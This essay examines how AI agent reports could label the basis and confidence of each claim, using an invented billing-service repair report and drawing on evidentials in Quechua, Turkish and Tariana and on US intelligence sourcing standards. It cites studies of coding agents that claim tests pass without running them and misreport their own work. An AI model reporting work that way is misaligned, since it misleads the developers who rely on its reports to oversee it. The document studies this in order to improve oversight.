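# Evidence labels from intelligence analysis, science and linguistics as models for AI agent reports

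## Agent reports and what a label can tell their reader

An evidence label is a mark on a statement that shows how its author came to it, how sure the author is, or both. Some languages build such labels into their grammar, intelligence agencies prescribe them for their analysts, and scientists spread them across the methods and limitations sections of a paper. Reports from AI agents now need them too. An agent works through a long task on its own and then sends a short message about the result. That message tends to mix what the agent observed with what it inferred, read or assumed, often in one confident tone.

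### How an agent works and what it leaves behind

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code runner, a search engine or a file system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory and web browsers among an agent's tools, and notes that users often state the goal in ordinary language.

The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a set format, for instance to run a command or open a file. The software around the model executes the request and returns the output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software adds each output to the text that the model reads next, and the model either makes another call or stops. A turn may contain hundreds of calls and always ends with a message to the user, such as "I added the architecture.md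 you asked for".

An agent report is the message in which an agent tells a person or another agent what it did and found. Large tasks often involve several agents, and a subordinate agent reports to the one that gave it the work. A programmer's handbook entry, *Verify what the agent did, not what it said it did*, warns that an agent's report is neither the changed code nor the test output.

The software that runs the agent logs each tool call and its output as the calls happen. This log is the execution record. The model writes the report afterwards, in the same way as it writes any other text. In a long task, the model may no longer have access to the whole record by then. Codex, for example, replaces a conversation that grows too long with a shorter list of items that represents it. The state of the world is separate from both the report and the record. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*,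 a guide to testing agents from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

An agent's report is far shorter than the record of its actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the two in a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. The median session contained 59 actions and the median report four claims, and on average a report referred to about one action in eleven. They note that some shortening is unavoidable, since a report that covered every action would be as long as the log. But readers then depend on the wording of a few sentences, and they do not always look further. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic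 systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one company, and found that they commonly skimmed an agent's output and summaries for signs of trouble. In a small formative study, Catalan, Monderin and Dizon (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, saw engineers' engagement decline as a task went on.

### A report with five claims

Suppose that a company runs a billing service, a program that charges customers and issues their invoices. Some invoices carry the wrong date. A developer asks a coding agent to find and repair the fault, and later receives this invented report:

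> The date fault in the billing service is fixed.
>
> 1. All 214 tests pass.
> 2. The fault came from a time-zone conversion.
> 3. The payment provider's timestamps are in UTC.
> 4. No other service calls the function I changed.
> 5. Month-end billing will not slow down.

The five claims are all short, flat statements, and a reader can't tell from the wording that the agent reached them in very different ways.

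A test is a small program that runs part of the code and compares the result with the right answer. The agent ran all 214 tests and saw them pass. It inferred the cause of the fault from a log in which every wrong date belonged to a payment made after 7 p.m. in New York. In winter, 7 p.m. in New York is midnight in UTC, the world's reference time, so a program that took the date straight from a UTC timestamp would put the next day's date on the invoice. The agent read in the payment provider's documentation that the timestamps are in UTC. It searched the code for other uses of the function and found none. It never measured the speed of month-end billing.

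The word "basis" refers to how the speaker came to a claim, whether by observing, inferring, being told or assuming. Reading documentation counts as being told. Claim 4 has a mixed basis, because the agent observed an empty search result and inferred from it that no other caller exists. A reader who knew the basis of each claim would have a different task for each.

| Claim | Basis | What the reader would do next |
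|---|---|---|
| 1. All 214 tests pass | Observed: the agent ran them | Find the test run in the execution record, and see whether any test covers a late-evening payment |
| 2. Time-zone conversion caused the fault | Inferred from a log | Read the log lines and ask what else happens at 7 p.m. |
| 3. Timestamps are in UTC | Told: the agent read the provider's documentation | Compare the documentation with a real timestamp |
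| 4. No other service calls the function | Inferred from an empty search | Find out which code the search covered, and ask the teams whose code it missed |
| 5. Month-end billing will not slow down | Assumed | Time a month-end run on a copy of the data before release |

A developer who can see the bases and has half an hour would probably spend most of it on claims 4 and 5, where the agent has done least. Without the bases, the developer can only check all five claims with equal care or accept all five. A programming tutorial, *Verify the work*, says of an agent's closing summary: "It reads like proof. It's a list of claims." It recommends matching the kind of evidence to the kind of claim, much as the table does.

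The agent in the example did run the tests, but a real agent may not have. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich quote a real report with the sentence "All tests pass." from a session whose record contains file reads and text searches through the test files, but no test run. On their reading, the report describes a state the agent may have believed it had reached as though the agent had observed it, which is different from making the claim up from nothing. Nearly a third of the 20,641 claims in their collection asserted an outcome of this sort, such as a repaired fault. These claims are the hardest to confirm directly from a log, because the reader needs to find the action that verified the outcome, and there may not have been one.

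Claim 2 also has counterparts. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied breakdowns that developers visibly objected to. In 22.58% of them, the agent reported inaccurately on its own work. Wrong diagnoses formed a separate group, in which the agent often settled early on a plausible explanation and went on as if it had confirmed it. In one example, the agent blamed stale cached files for a build failure that was specific to one file. An "inferred" label would not have corrected the diagnosis, but it might have prompted the developer to ask for the evidence sooner.

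### Why basis and confidence come apart

Confidence is how strongly the speaker believes a claim, expressed in words or as a number. The billing report shows why it can't be inferred from the claim's basis by ranking observation highest and assumption lowest.

If all 214 tests in claim 1 use a payment at noon, they passed before the repair too, so their passing afterwards doesn't show whether the fault is fixed. The result is true and the agent observed it, but it would still mislead the many readers who would take it to mean that the invoices are now right. Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers treating passed tests as a guarantee of correct code, although several of these developers added that this works only if the tests are good.

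For claim 2, suppose the log runs from January to April. When New York moves its clocks forward in March, midnight UTC shifts from 7 p.m. to 8 p.m. local time. If the wrong dates also begin an hour later from that day on, a time-zone fault explains the shift exactly, while a nightly job that starts at 7 p.m. local time does not. The inference is then close to certain, although nobody observed the faulty conversion. The labels "observed" on claim 1 and "inferred" on claim 2 would both be correct, but they would lead a careless reader to trust claim 1 more when claim 2 deserves more trust.

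The same problem arises in the Gene Ontology, a shared database of what genes do, where every entry carries an evidence code such as "Inferred from Direct Assay". The *Guide to GO Evidence Codes* cautions that the codes "are not statements of the quality of the annotation", since some methods under a given code are more reliable than others, and a laboratory may apply a method well or badly. In linguistics, *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) similarly separates the source of a speaker's information from the speaker's commitment to it, and treats the source's trustworthiness as something that can shift that commitment. Claim 3 would have the basis "told" whether the agent found it in the provider's current manual or in an old forum post, but the two sources would justify quite different levels of confidence in it.

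A reader also cannot infer the basis for a claim from its confidence score. *Knowledization* (2026) argues that a single score does not show which source supports a claim or whether the evidence warrants more than a tentative inference. If the agent put 90% on both claim 3 and claim 5, the scores would be identical even though the developer could open supporting documentation for only one of them.

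### Four choices in any labelling convention

A label is any mark on a claim or document that shows its basis, the level of confidence in it, or both. The designer of a labeling convention has to decide which of these to mark. "Inferred from a log, 95%" marks both, but it is longer than a label that marks only one, and either part can be wrong.

The designer must also decide whether to mark each claim or the document as a whole. One line reading "Confidence: high" above the billing report would apply equally to the test run and the guess about month-end speed. A note on the whole document is better suited to facts that affect every claim, such as the agent's lack of access to the live database. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, distinguishes levels of detail from the entire run down to a single claim or word fragment.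 The finest level takes the most resources. For reports with a median of four claims, though, a short mark on each claim would add little reading.

The vocabulary may be fixed or free. The Gene Ontology codes are fixed, so a program can count and compare them. The smallest fixed sets have two terms, such as "verified" and "assumed". Free wording can state conditions that no code covers. *Report Verification Honestly*, a short guide for agents, rejects the sentence "Tests pass." and prefers one that names the command, gives its result and lists the checks that did not run. For claim 1, that might read, "Ran the full test suite, 214 passed; no test covers payments after 7 p.m." The developer learns more from this than from "observed", but it is harder for a program to check.

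A label can come from the agent making the claim (a self-tag), from another person or model that adds it afterwards, or from the software that keeps the execution record. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction for links between claims and evidence, and rank the agent's own declarations as the weakest, because a citation that an agent supplies need not support the sentence it accompanies. Software is more dependable but can label fewer kinds of claim. It can attach to claim 1 the fact that the test command ran and succeeded, but a person or model has to judge whether the log supports the diagnosis in claim 2. Independence also matters for showing that a record is complete. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) relies on a result by Zhao and colleagues that a record written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing is missing from it.

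One published convention shows how the choices work together. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) includes the instructions for the first version of its agent. They required the agent's final message to cite numbered lines in a file or in the output of a command wherever relevant. The agent itself thus marks the basis of individual claims, in a fixed format. In the billing report, claim 1 would cite the lines that show 214 passes, and claim 2 would cite the log. Claim 4 rests on a search that found nothing. Such a search may print nothing, and the instructions forbid citations of empty lines. Claim 4 could then appear without a citation, like claim 5, and the reader could not tell that the agent had checked claim 4 but not claim 5.

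### Four human practices and the question of transfer

Human conventions have settled these choices in several ways:

- Many languages have evidentials, grammatical forms that mark the basis of a statement; de Haan, in *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality*, counts them in 237 of 418 languages.
- Intelligence standards, such as those of the United States, ask analysts to describe their sources, to express probability in set terms, and to rate separately the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment.
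- Scientific papers set out in a methods section how the authors obtained their results, and in a limitations section what might undermine them.
- Some essayists, mainly online, open with a note on epistemic status, which tells readers in free wording how sure the author is and what work lies behind the piece.

All four developed among people who can penalise one another for a false label. A listener can challenge a speaker, a supervisor can send back an analyst's draft, and a scientist or essayist can lose their reputation. An agent that labels a guess "observed" has no career to lose and may not remember the reader's complaint. An agent can easily copy the form of any of these labels. The question is which of them would still be informative without those penalties, and how far training and automatic checks against the execution record can replace them.

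## Grammatical markers of how a speaker knows

An English speaker can say "It rained last night" without indicating whether they saw the rain, noticed wet streets in the morning or heard about it from a neighbour. Adding "I saw" or "apparently" is optional. Speakers of many other languages express the difference with an evidential, often a suffix. Where the grammar requires evidentials, they are the closest human counterpart to a rule that an agent must mark the basis of every claim in its report. Evidentials work differently in Cuzco Quechua, Turkish and Tariana, and the differences bear on how such a rule would work.

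### Cuzco Quechua: what the speaker does with a claim

In *Semantics and Pragmatics of Evidentials in Cuzco Quechua*, Faller (2002) studied three enclitics in Cuzco Quechua, a language of the Peruvian Andes. Enclitics are short endings that can attach to almost any kind of word in a sentence. An equals sign shows where the enclitic begins.

| Sentence | Gloss | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *Para-sha-n=mi* | rain-PROGRESSIVE-3=mi | It is raining; the speaker sees it |
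| *Para-sha-n=chá* | rain-PROGRESSIVE-3=chá | It might or must be raining; the speaker conjectures it |
| *Para-sha-n=si* | rain-PROGRESSIVE-3=si | It is raining; someone told the speaker |

On Faller's account, the ending *=mi* means that the speaker has the best possible grounds for the type of information given, not necessarily that the speaker saw it. To say with *=mi* that Pilar ate bread, the speaker must have watched her eat it, since anyone present could have done so. To say that a sister has gone to Lima, a speaker in Cuzco needs only the sister's own word. Although nobody can see an absence, a speaker who has searched a whole backpack can use *=mi* to say that something is not in it.

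Quechua speakers who have never visited the rainforest use *=mi* to say that monkeys live there, because this is general knowledge. A speaker can use *=mi* to say that Africa has elephants only if they learned it from an authority, such as a teacher, and can say more about the topic, for instance that Africa is a continent. Someone who has only heard the bare fact uses *=si*. The ending *=chá* covers everything that speakers work out for themselves, from a near-certain inference to a guess. A speaker can use it to say that a girl is at school after noticing that her bag and uniform are gone, or with no evidence at all.

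Faller explains the three endings with speech act theory, which the philosopher John Searle and his colleagues developed from J. L. Austin's ideas. The theory separates what an utterance describes from what the speaker does with it, such as asserting, asking or ordering. Each act has sincerity conditions, the states of mind a speaker must have for the act to be sincere. For example, a person who asserts that it is raining must believe it. In the table, *p* stands for "it is raining", *s* for the speaker and *h* for the hearer.

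| Ending | Act | Sincerity conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Assert *p* | Bel(*s*, *p*): *s* believes *p* |
| *=mi* | Assert *p* | Bel(*s*, *p*), and Bpg(*s*, *p*): *s* has the best possible grounds for *p* |
| *=chá* | Assert ◇*p* ("*p* is possible") | Bel(*s*, ◇*p*), and *s* reached this belief by reasoning |
| *=si* | Present *p* | ∃*s*₂ [Assert(*s*₂, *p*) ∧ *s*₂ ∉ {*h*, *s*}]: someone other than *s* and *h* asserted *p* |

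The row for *=si* contains no condition about the speaker's belief, so *=si* does not commit the speaker to the claim. A person who says *Para-sha-n=si* while thinking that the sun is out is still sincere, provided that somebody else did say it was raining. None of the five basic kinds of speech act in Searle's theory fits, so Faller adds a sixth, presentation.

The main rival approach, which is semantic, treats evidentials like the English words "must" and "might", as part of what the sentence describes. In possible-world semantics, "It must be raining" is true if it is raining in every situation that fits the speaker's information, and "It might be raining" is true if it is raining in at least one. Most formal analyses of evidentials before Faller's took this approach, chiefly for verb forms that also express tense or modality. Faller argues that it fails for *=mi* and *=si*, partly because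 of how they behave with negation. If someone says with *=si* that Pilar didn't eat bread, it means that the speaker heard that she didn't, and it can never mean that the speaker didn't hear that she did. If the report were part of what the sentence describes, "not" should be able to apply to it. The semantic approach also has trouble explaining how a speaker can use *=si* for something they think impossible. Faller's own account is weakest on *=chá*, which seems to change both the content and the sincerity conditions, and Faller concedes that it fits neither theory neatly.

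An agent needs something like *=si*, because much of what it passes on comes from documents it can't check. An agent that writes "According to the provider's manual, the timestamps are in UTC" reports the claim without vouching for it. But the developer then has to decide whether to believe the manual, and an agent that marked everything this way would leave all the judgment to its reader.

Faller also replaces De Haan's single strong-to-weak ranking of evidentials with two scales. De Haan had put seeing first, then other senses, then inference, with reports last. One of Faller's scales orders evidence by how much inference it involves, and the other orders reports by how many people they have passed through. Direct evidence is at the top of both, but a conjecture and a report have no fixed order. An agent's labels should work the same way, so "told" need not rank below "inferred".

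Related languages can use the endings differently. Grzech found that in Tena Kichwa, a Quechuan language of Ecuador, *=mi* has more to do with the speaker's authority over the information than with a type of evidence. Faller's condition that a speaker must be able to say more about elephants already suggests a connection with authority, and some earlier researchers thought *=mi* marked certainty in other varieties. Linguists have had to establish what the ending means separately for each community, and developers likewise cannot assume that two agents mean the same thing by "verified".

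### Turkish: what an unmarked claim suggests

Turkish speakers choose between two suffixes when they talk about the past. Linguists write them *-DI* and *-mIş*, with capitals for the sounds that change to fit the word.

| Sentence | Gloss | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *Ahmet Ali'yi gör-dü* | Ahmet Ali-OBJECT see-*DI* | Ahmet saw Ali (the speaker witnessed it) |
| *Ahmet Ali'yi gör-müş* | Ahmet Ali-OBJECT see-*mIş* | Ahmet apparently saw Ali (the speaker inferred or heard it) |

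Speakers use the Turkish suffix *-mIş* both for events they inferred and for events they heard about, so the suffix alone does not show which they mean. They also use it for surprises and in jokes, myths and accounts of dreams (Tosun, Vaid and Geraci, 2013, *Does obligatory linguistic marking of source of evidence affect source memory?*).

Linguists disagree about what *-DI* marks. Tosun and her co-authors follow the traditional description, in which it marks events the speaker experienced directly. Others hold that it is an ordinary past tense, and that listeners infer firsthand experience because a speaker with only hearsay would have used *-mIş*. Aikhenvald (2023), in *Speaking about knowledge*, describes the corresponding form in most Turkic languages as a neutral past, although in a few of them it seems to have become a true firsthand marker.

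Cuzco Quechua shows the same effect more plainly, because its evidentials are optional. According to Faller, listeners assume that a sentence without an evidential ending rests on the best possible grounds, unless the sentences around it are all reports. Similarly, if an agent marks only the claims it inferred or read, its reader will probably take the unmarked ones as observed, so a forgotten mark would make a claim look better supported than it is. A convention could prevent this by requiring a mark on observed claims too and treating any unmarked claim as assumed.

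### Tariana: five obligatory markers

Tariana, an Arawak language of north-western Brazil, has five evidentials, and speakers must use one in every statement. The forms also show tense, so each evidential has several variants. Aikhenvald, who has worked with Tariana communities for over thirty years, takes all examples from natural speech.

| Evidential | Basis | Example | Gloss | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
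| Visual | The speaker saw it, or anyone could | *khenolena-**ka**-niki diha* | be.nauseous-VISUAL-fully he | He is very nauseous (he is vomiting) |
| Nonvisual | The speaker heard, smelt, tasted or felt it | *khenolena-**mahka**-niki nhua* | be.nauseous-NONVISUAL-fully I | I am very nauseous |
| Inferred | The speaker saw its traces | *doismil-**nihka** diñeiru* | two.thousand-INFERRED money | Two thousand in money (had reached my account) |
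| Assumed | Reasoning, common sense or shared knowledge | *hiku-**sina** wathanina-se* | be.thus-ASSUMED beginning-at | This has been the case from the beginning |
| Reported | Someone else said it | *maca-**pidaka*** | be.fine-REPORTED | (Our daughter) is fine |

The man who received the two thousand had looked at his bank account, but he used the inferred form instead of the visual form in a voice message to Aikhenvald, who could not see the statement. Tariana speakers prefer the inferred form when they had access to the visible traces and the listener did not, and the assumed form for what both already know. The markers therefore carry some information about the listener's position as well as the speaker's. Developers who read agent reports are in much the same position as Aikhenvald. The agent had access to the test output and the reader did not, which is a reason to include a pointer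 to the output along with the word "observed".

Agents mostly write in languages without evidentials. Tariana speakers face the same limitation when they speak Portuguese, and they add phrases such as *eu vi* ("I saw"), *escutei* ("I heard") and *contaram* ("they recounted"). They do this about once a paragraph, whereas Tariana has a marker in every sentence. *Tenho prova* ("I have proof") can stand for either the visual or the inferred form, so that distinction is lost. For the assumed form, speakers often use *parece* ("it seems"), which sounds doubtful, although the Tariana form does not. An English label such as "assumed" has the same drawback, since few English readers would apply it to something that everybody knows.

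### Source and certainty

Linguists distinguish evidentiality, which marks a speaker's source, from epistemic modality, which marks how certain or likely the speaker considers a claim. In an agent report, these correspond to the basis for a claim and the confidence in it. Aikhenvald insists that evidentiality has no direct connection with truth or reliability. In Shipibo-Konibo, a language of Peru, marking a claim as reported does not make it less reliable, and speakers use a separate marker to express commitment to a report or doubt about it. Aikhenvald attributes linguists' confusion of the two categories partly to translation, because "they say" sounds sceptical in English even where the original is neutral.

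The distinction also explains how a person can lie with an evidential. Suppose a Tariana speaker has only heard that a boat arrived and deliberately reports it with the visual form. If the boat did arrive, the claim is true, but the speaker has lied about having seen it. An agent that marks "All 214 tests pass" as observed without having run them makes the same kind of false statement, whatever the cause. A developer who runs the tests and sees them pass would confirm the claim and miss the false label. The label needs to be checked separately from the claim, just as speakers of languages with evidentials challenge a wrong marker separately.

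Forms that mark a speaker's source often also suggest how certain the claim is. The Estonian reported form suggests that the speaker doesn't vouch for the claim. Aikhenvald finds such overtones in many systems, especially small ones with only two forms. Wintu, a language of California, had five evidentials in the 1930s. By the 1950s only the visual and reported ones survived, and they had strong overtones of certainty and doubt, possibly under pressure from English. A label set of "verified" and "assumed" also has only two forms, and readers will probably take it as a scale of confidence whatever its designer intended.

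*Perceiving Speaker's Certainty* (2025) describes a Bulgarian study in which two characters drew conflicting conclusions from a football crowd's reactions about which team had scored. One used an evidential form and the other a plain one, and participants judged the speaker who used the evidential to be less certain. Both speakers were inferring from the crowd, so the difference in perceived certainty came from the marking. An agent that honestly marks its inferences may therefore seem less reliable than one that doesn't, which creates an incentive to leave them unmarked.

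Speakers' trust in a source also affects which marker they choose. Karakaş and Şimşek, in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (April 2026), asked 75 native speakers to supply the last word of sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ...". Every critical sentence named an outside source. Half of these sources were generally trusted, such as an official gazette, a hospital notice or an official email. The other half included a neighbour, a passer-by and an anonymous Telegram group. A separate group had confirmed that they found the official sources more credible.

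In about 29% of the experiment's 3,000 critical trials, the answer contained neither suffix. Among the rest, *-DI* made up 67.7% of choices for trusted sources and 51.8% for distrusted ones. If the suffixes marked only the type of source, *-mIş* should have dominated throughout, because every sentence was a report. Instead, participants chose *-DI* at least half the time even for gossip, and more often when they had reason to believe the source. The result is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of *-DI* as "I witnessed this", though the researchers do not regard the dispute as settled. Participants may also have used the suffix for something else because "according to" had already named the source.

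The researchers gave a larger set of 200 sentences to ten language models, with three different prompts. When the models had to fill the gap freely, between 0% and 64.5% of their answers were usable, depending on the model. One version of Google's Gemma 3 shifted in the human direction, from 98.5% *-DI* for trusted sources to 88.9% for distrusted ones. Another model, Orbita, shifted the opposite way, from 67.5% to 81.5%. When the models only had to choose between two finished words, most leaned slightly in the human direction, but no single model's effect was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Many gave the same answer each time they saw a sentence but matched the expected suffix little more often than chance, so they seem to have had a stable preference for one suffix, whatever the source. These were mostly small open models, several of them adapted for Turkish,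 and the strongest models of 2026 might behave differently. Still, the results show that a model can apply a label consistently without using it to track anything, so consistency alone is poor evidence that an agent's labels are informative.

### Does obligatory marking improve memory for sources?

Turkish speakers constantly practice separating what they witnessed from what they did not. This could plausibly make them better at source monitoring, the psychologists' term for keeping track of where one's knowledge came from. If it did, making an agent label every claim might also improve its grasp of its own evidence.

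Turkish children start using *-DI* before the age of two and *-mIş* a few months later. They understand the suffixes much later, according to a summary of work by Aksu-Koç, Slobin and others in *Does evidentiality support source monitoring and false belief understanding?* (Kandemirci, Theakston and colleagues, 2023). Four-year-olds can recognise that a speaker who uses *-mIş*, the indirect form, did not witness the event, but children cannot say why one suffix is right and the other wrong until they are five or six.

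In 2007 Ögel gave Turkish children aged three to six two tasks. In the first, the children saw what was in a set of containers, heard about it or guessed it from a clue, then had to say what was inside and how they knew. Those who used the suffixes better did no better on this task. In the second, the children learned new facts from an experimenter or a puppet, and a week later had to recall the facts and where they had learned them. Correct use of the suffix for reports predicted success on this task. Turkish four-year-olds scored 40.3%, compared with 24.1% for English-speaking four-year-olds in a different study.

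That comparison is weak because the two groups did not take the test under the same conditions. Ünal, Pinto and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring sources of event memories*, add that the children had to remember which person had told them something, which *-mIş* does not encode. Tosun and Vaid, in *Evidentiality in discourse*, say the gap had also closed by age six. In 2007, Papafragou and colleagues gave the same tasks to preschoolers who spoke English and preschoolers who spoke Korean, which also has evidentials. In one task, the children had to say where an object was hidden in a doll's house and how they knew. The two groups did equally well.

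Kandemirci and colleagues tested 100 three- and four-year-olds in Turkey and the UK. Among the Turkish children, use of the direct evidential predicted source monitoring after controlling for age, gender, vocabulary and short-term memory. *Turkish preschoolers show an advantage in their understanding* (2026) suggests that having to mark evidence with suffixes gives children "a mental tag" for how they learned something. But the correlation could also arise if children who are good at tracking sources learn the suffixes sooner.

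Tosun and colleagues tested adults' memory for sentences. Participants read 30 sentences, half in a firsthand form and half in a non-firsthand form, and believed that the researchers were measuring their comprehension. The English non-firsthand sentences contained a word such as "reportedly" or "allegedly". After a five-minute rest, participants took a surprise test. They had to pick out the old sentences from new ones and say which form they had read. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the form.

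| Group | Firsthand sentences | Non-firsthand sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 21 English speakers | 62.2% | 66.0% |
| 26 Turkish speakers | 64.6% | 42.2% |
| 29 Turkish–English bilinguals, tested in Turkish | 67.4% | 39.6% |

The researchers had expected obligatory marking to go with better memory for sources overall. Instead, Turkish speakers matched English speakers on firsthand sentences and did much worse on non-firsthand ones, often remembering a report as a firsthand account. In a second experiment, 27 bilinguals took the test in both languages and scored 42.4% on non-firsthand sentences in Turkish and 67.5% in English. Tosun and her co-authors favour the explanation that Turkish speakers give less weight to information marked as secondhand and so store it less well. *Does source reliability moderate the survival processing effect?* (2024) cites a study by Aydın and Fitneva in which Turkish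 adults recalled sentences with *-DI* better than sentences with *-mIş*.

Ünal and colleagues object that the test was unequal because English speakers had to remember whether an extra adverb was there, while Turkish speakers had to remember which of two short suffixes they had seen. Tosun and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and argued that if the adverbs were easier to notice, English speakers should have remembered the non-firsthand sentences better than the firsthand ones. They said no such difference appeared, but it did appear in one comparison in their second experiment (71.9% against 60.6%). The objection therefore has some merit as an explanation of the gap between the languages, but it does not explain why Turkish speakers did worse on one suffix than on the other.

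Ünal and her co-authors used photographs to take wording out of the task. In one experiment, 50 English and 50 Turkish speakers looked at pictures, some of which showed only the aftermath of an event. Later they saw the event itself and said whether they had seen it before. People in both groups often claimed to have seen what they had only inferred. They answered correctly 69% of the time when the aftermath was far removed from the event and 64% when it was close. The researchers found no difference between the two language groups.

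On this evidence, having to mark sources does not make people better at remembering them, and people may forget the marks too. An agent could lose track of its sources in a similar way. If the software condenses a long conversation, "the manual gives the timestamps as UTC" could become "the timestamps are in UTC", and the agent would then have no basis for a "told" label. Unlike a person, an agent has an execution record that shows how each piece of information arrived. It would be safer to attach the label when the information arrives and keep the two together than to ask the model to reconstruct the label for the final report.

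### From television to tool output

Labeling information as it arrives requires deciding which label fits each channel. Aikhenvald recorded how Tariana speakers have made these decisions as new media reached them over the past few decades. They use the visual form for what they learn from television and the internet, the nonvisual form for radio, and the assumed form for what they have read, which they treat as generally available knowledge. Speakers of Shipibo-Konibo also treat television as direct experience, but prefer the reported form for what they read in a newspaper or book.

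Speakers took longer to settle on a form for telephone calls. One man made his first call in 1996 and reported what he had heard with the nonvisual form: "She told me (nonvisual), I will come." In 2012 he still had no phone of his own and still used that form. By then another man, an aspiring politician who used his mobile every day, was reporting calls with the visual form. When Aikhenvald looked surprised, he explained that he had talked to the woman on the phone "as if I saw her". People who use WhatsApp regularly now use the visual form for its voice messages too, while older speakers who depend on relatives to operate the phone use the reported form.

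Familiarity with a medium thus seems to have moved it towards the visual category, although someone who calls every day is no better placed to know whether the person at the other end is right. Some of the difference between the generations may also come from what each speaker chose to mark. In the politician's sentence, "It will be good, she said to me", the visual marker is on "said", so he vouches for the conversation and leaves open whether it will be good. In an older woman's message that "our daughter is (reportedly) fine", the marker for reported information is on the news itself.

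Agents can make the same mistake. An agent could truthfully label "I read in the manual that the timestamps are in UTC" as "observed", because it did read the manual. But the developer wants to know about the timestamps, and the agent has only been told about those. The label should apply to the claim the reader will act on, so here it should be "told".

An agent has at least four channels to classify. One of them, tool output, covers very different things. A test runner returns the result of something that has just happened, which is close to seeing it. A search engine returns text that other people wrote, which should count as told, like any other document the agent retrieves. A message from another agent is also told, even if that agent marked its claim "observed". A report that passes through three agents is thirdhand by the end, and on Faller's scale for reports it grows weaker with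 each step.

Training memory (what the model absorbed from its training text) has no good human parallel. The Tariana assumed form comes closest, since it covers what everybody knows. Faller's rule for *=mi* would be dangerous here. It allows the strongest marker for general knowledge if the speaker learned it from an authority and can say more about the topic. A language model can say more about almost any topic, even when it is wrong, and it usually can't identify the text from which it learned a fact. Training memory therefore needs its own class, so that readers know the agent looked nothing up. Designers can also take classes from outside grammar, as some agent software does from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy.

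### The billing report with evidentials

The table gives the closest Tariana category for each of the five claims from the billing report and, for comparison, the Cuzco Quechua ending that Faller's rules would suggest.

| Claim | Tariana-style marker | Cuzco Quechua ending | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All 214 tests pass | Visual | *=mi* | The agent ran the tests and received the result |
| 2. Time-zone conversion caused the fault | Inferred | *=chá* | The wrong dates in the log are traces of the cause |
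| 3. Timestamps are in UTC | Reported | *=si*, or *=mi* if the manual counts as an authority | The agent read it in the provider's documentation |
| 4. No other service calls the function | Inferred | *=mi* if the search covered all the code, otherwise *=chá* | The agent searched and found nothing |
| 5. Month-end billing will not slow down | Assumed | *=chá* | The agent measured nothing |

The Tariana categories separate claim 2 from claim 5, so the developer can tell a diagnosis supported by a log from a guess. Marking both with *=chá* would hide that difference. The table departs from Tariana usage for claim 3. Tariana speakers use the assumed form for what they have read, which would give claim 3 the same marker as claim 5. The Shipibo-Konibo treatment of reading suits an agent better, because only claim 3 has a document that the developer can open.

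Claim 4 fits the Tariana system worst. The inferred form requires visible traces, and an empty search provides none. A Tariana speaker would use the nonvisual form to say "I did not see any other caller", but Claim 4 is stronger than that. The Quechua rule is more useful here because it depends on whether the agent searched all the code, the equivalent of looking through the whole backpack. If some of the company's services keep their code where the agent could not search, *=mi* is wrong, and the developer needs to know which places those are, which no marker in either language can convey.

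## Source grades, confidence levels and stated assumptions in intelligence reports

Intelligence analysts are in much the same position as the agent that repaired the billing service. They draw on material that their readers mostly can't see and condense it into a few pages for someone who has to act on it. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 governs how they label what they write. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Most of the directive's labels are phrases or sentences, which give an analyst more room than an evidential suffix does to explain the limits of the evidence.

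### Directive 203 and its nine standards

Two failures led to the directive: the attacks of 11 September 2001, and an estimate of October 2002 that wrongly credited Iraq with weapons of mass destruction. In 2004 Congress passed a law that required regular reviews of how well intelligence reports handled evidence and uncertainty. ODNI issued the first version of Directive 203 in 2007 and replaced it in 2015. It covers all the analysis that the agencies produce, apart from purely law-enforcement information. Analysts must be objective, independent of politics and timely, and must use all available sources. They must also meet nine standards of "tradecraft", the agencies' word for professional method:

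1. Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods.
2. Express and explain the uncertainty of major judgments.
3. Distinguish information from assumptions and judgments.
4. Analyse alternatives.
5. Show why the analysis matters to its reader.
6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones on the same topic.
8. Make accurate judgments.
9. Use visual material where it helps.

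Standards 1 to 3 cover labels. Their wording has not changed since 2015, although ODNI later added annual training for analysts and reorganised the office of the ombuds, who hears complaints about analysis. ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* records a new approval in June 2023. By mid-2026, no replacement had appeared in ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, or in the Federation of American Scientists' index, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*. The official list carries a notice that ODNI is reviewing its policies for compliance with "Executive direction", so changes may follow.

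### Describing a source in words

Standard 1 requires analysts to identify their sources and describe what affects their quality, such as the age of the information, the source's access to the facts, possible bias and the risk of deception. A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (number 206), requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever a judgment depends on a source. The note should cite the most original source that has the information in usable form, with enough detail for a reader to find it. A source descriptor briefly describes that source's strengths and weaknesses. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary statement on all the sources, including which matter most to the main judgments and where they support or contradict one another.

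For claim 3 in the billing report, an agent following Directive 206 might write: "The payment provider's manual gives the timestamps as UTC. The provider runs the system and should know, but this page is older than the provider's latest software release." If a subordinate agent had found the page, the agent writing the report would still cite the manual rather than the subordinate's message, because the manual is the more original source.

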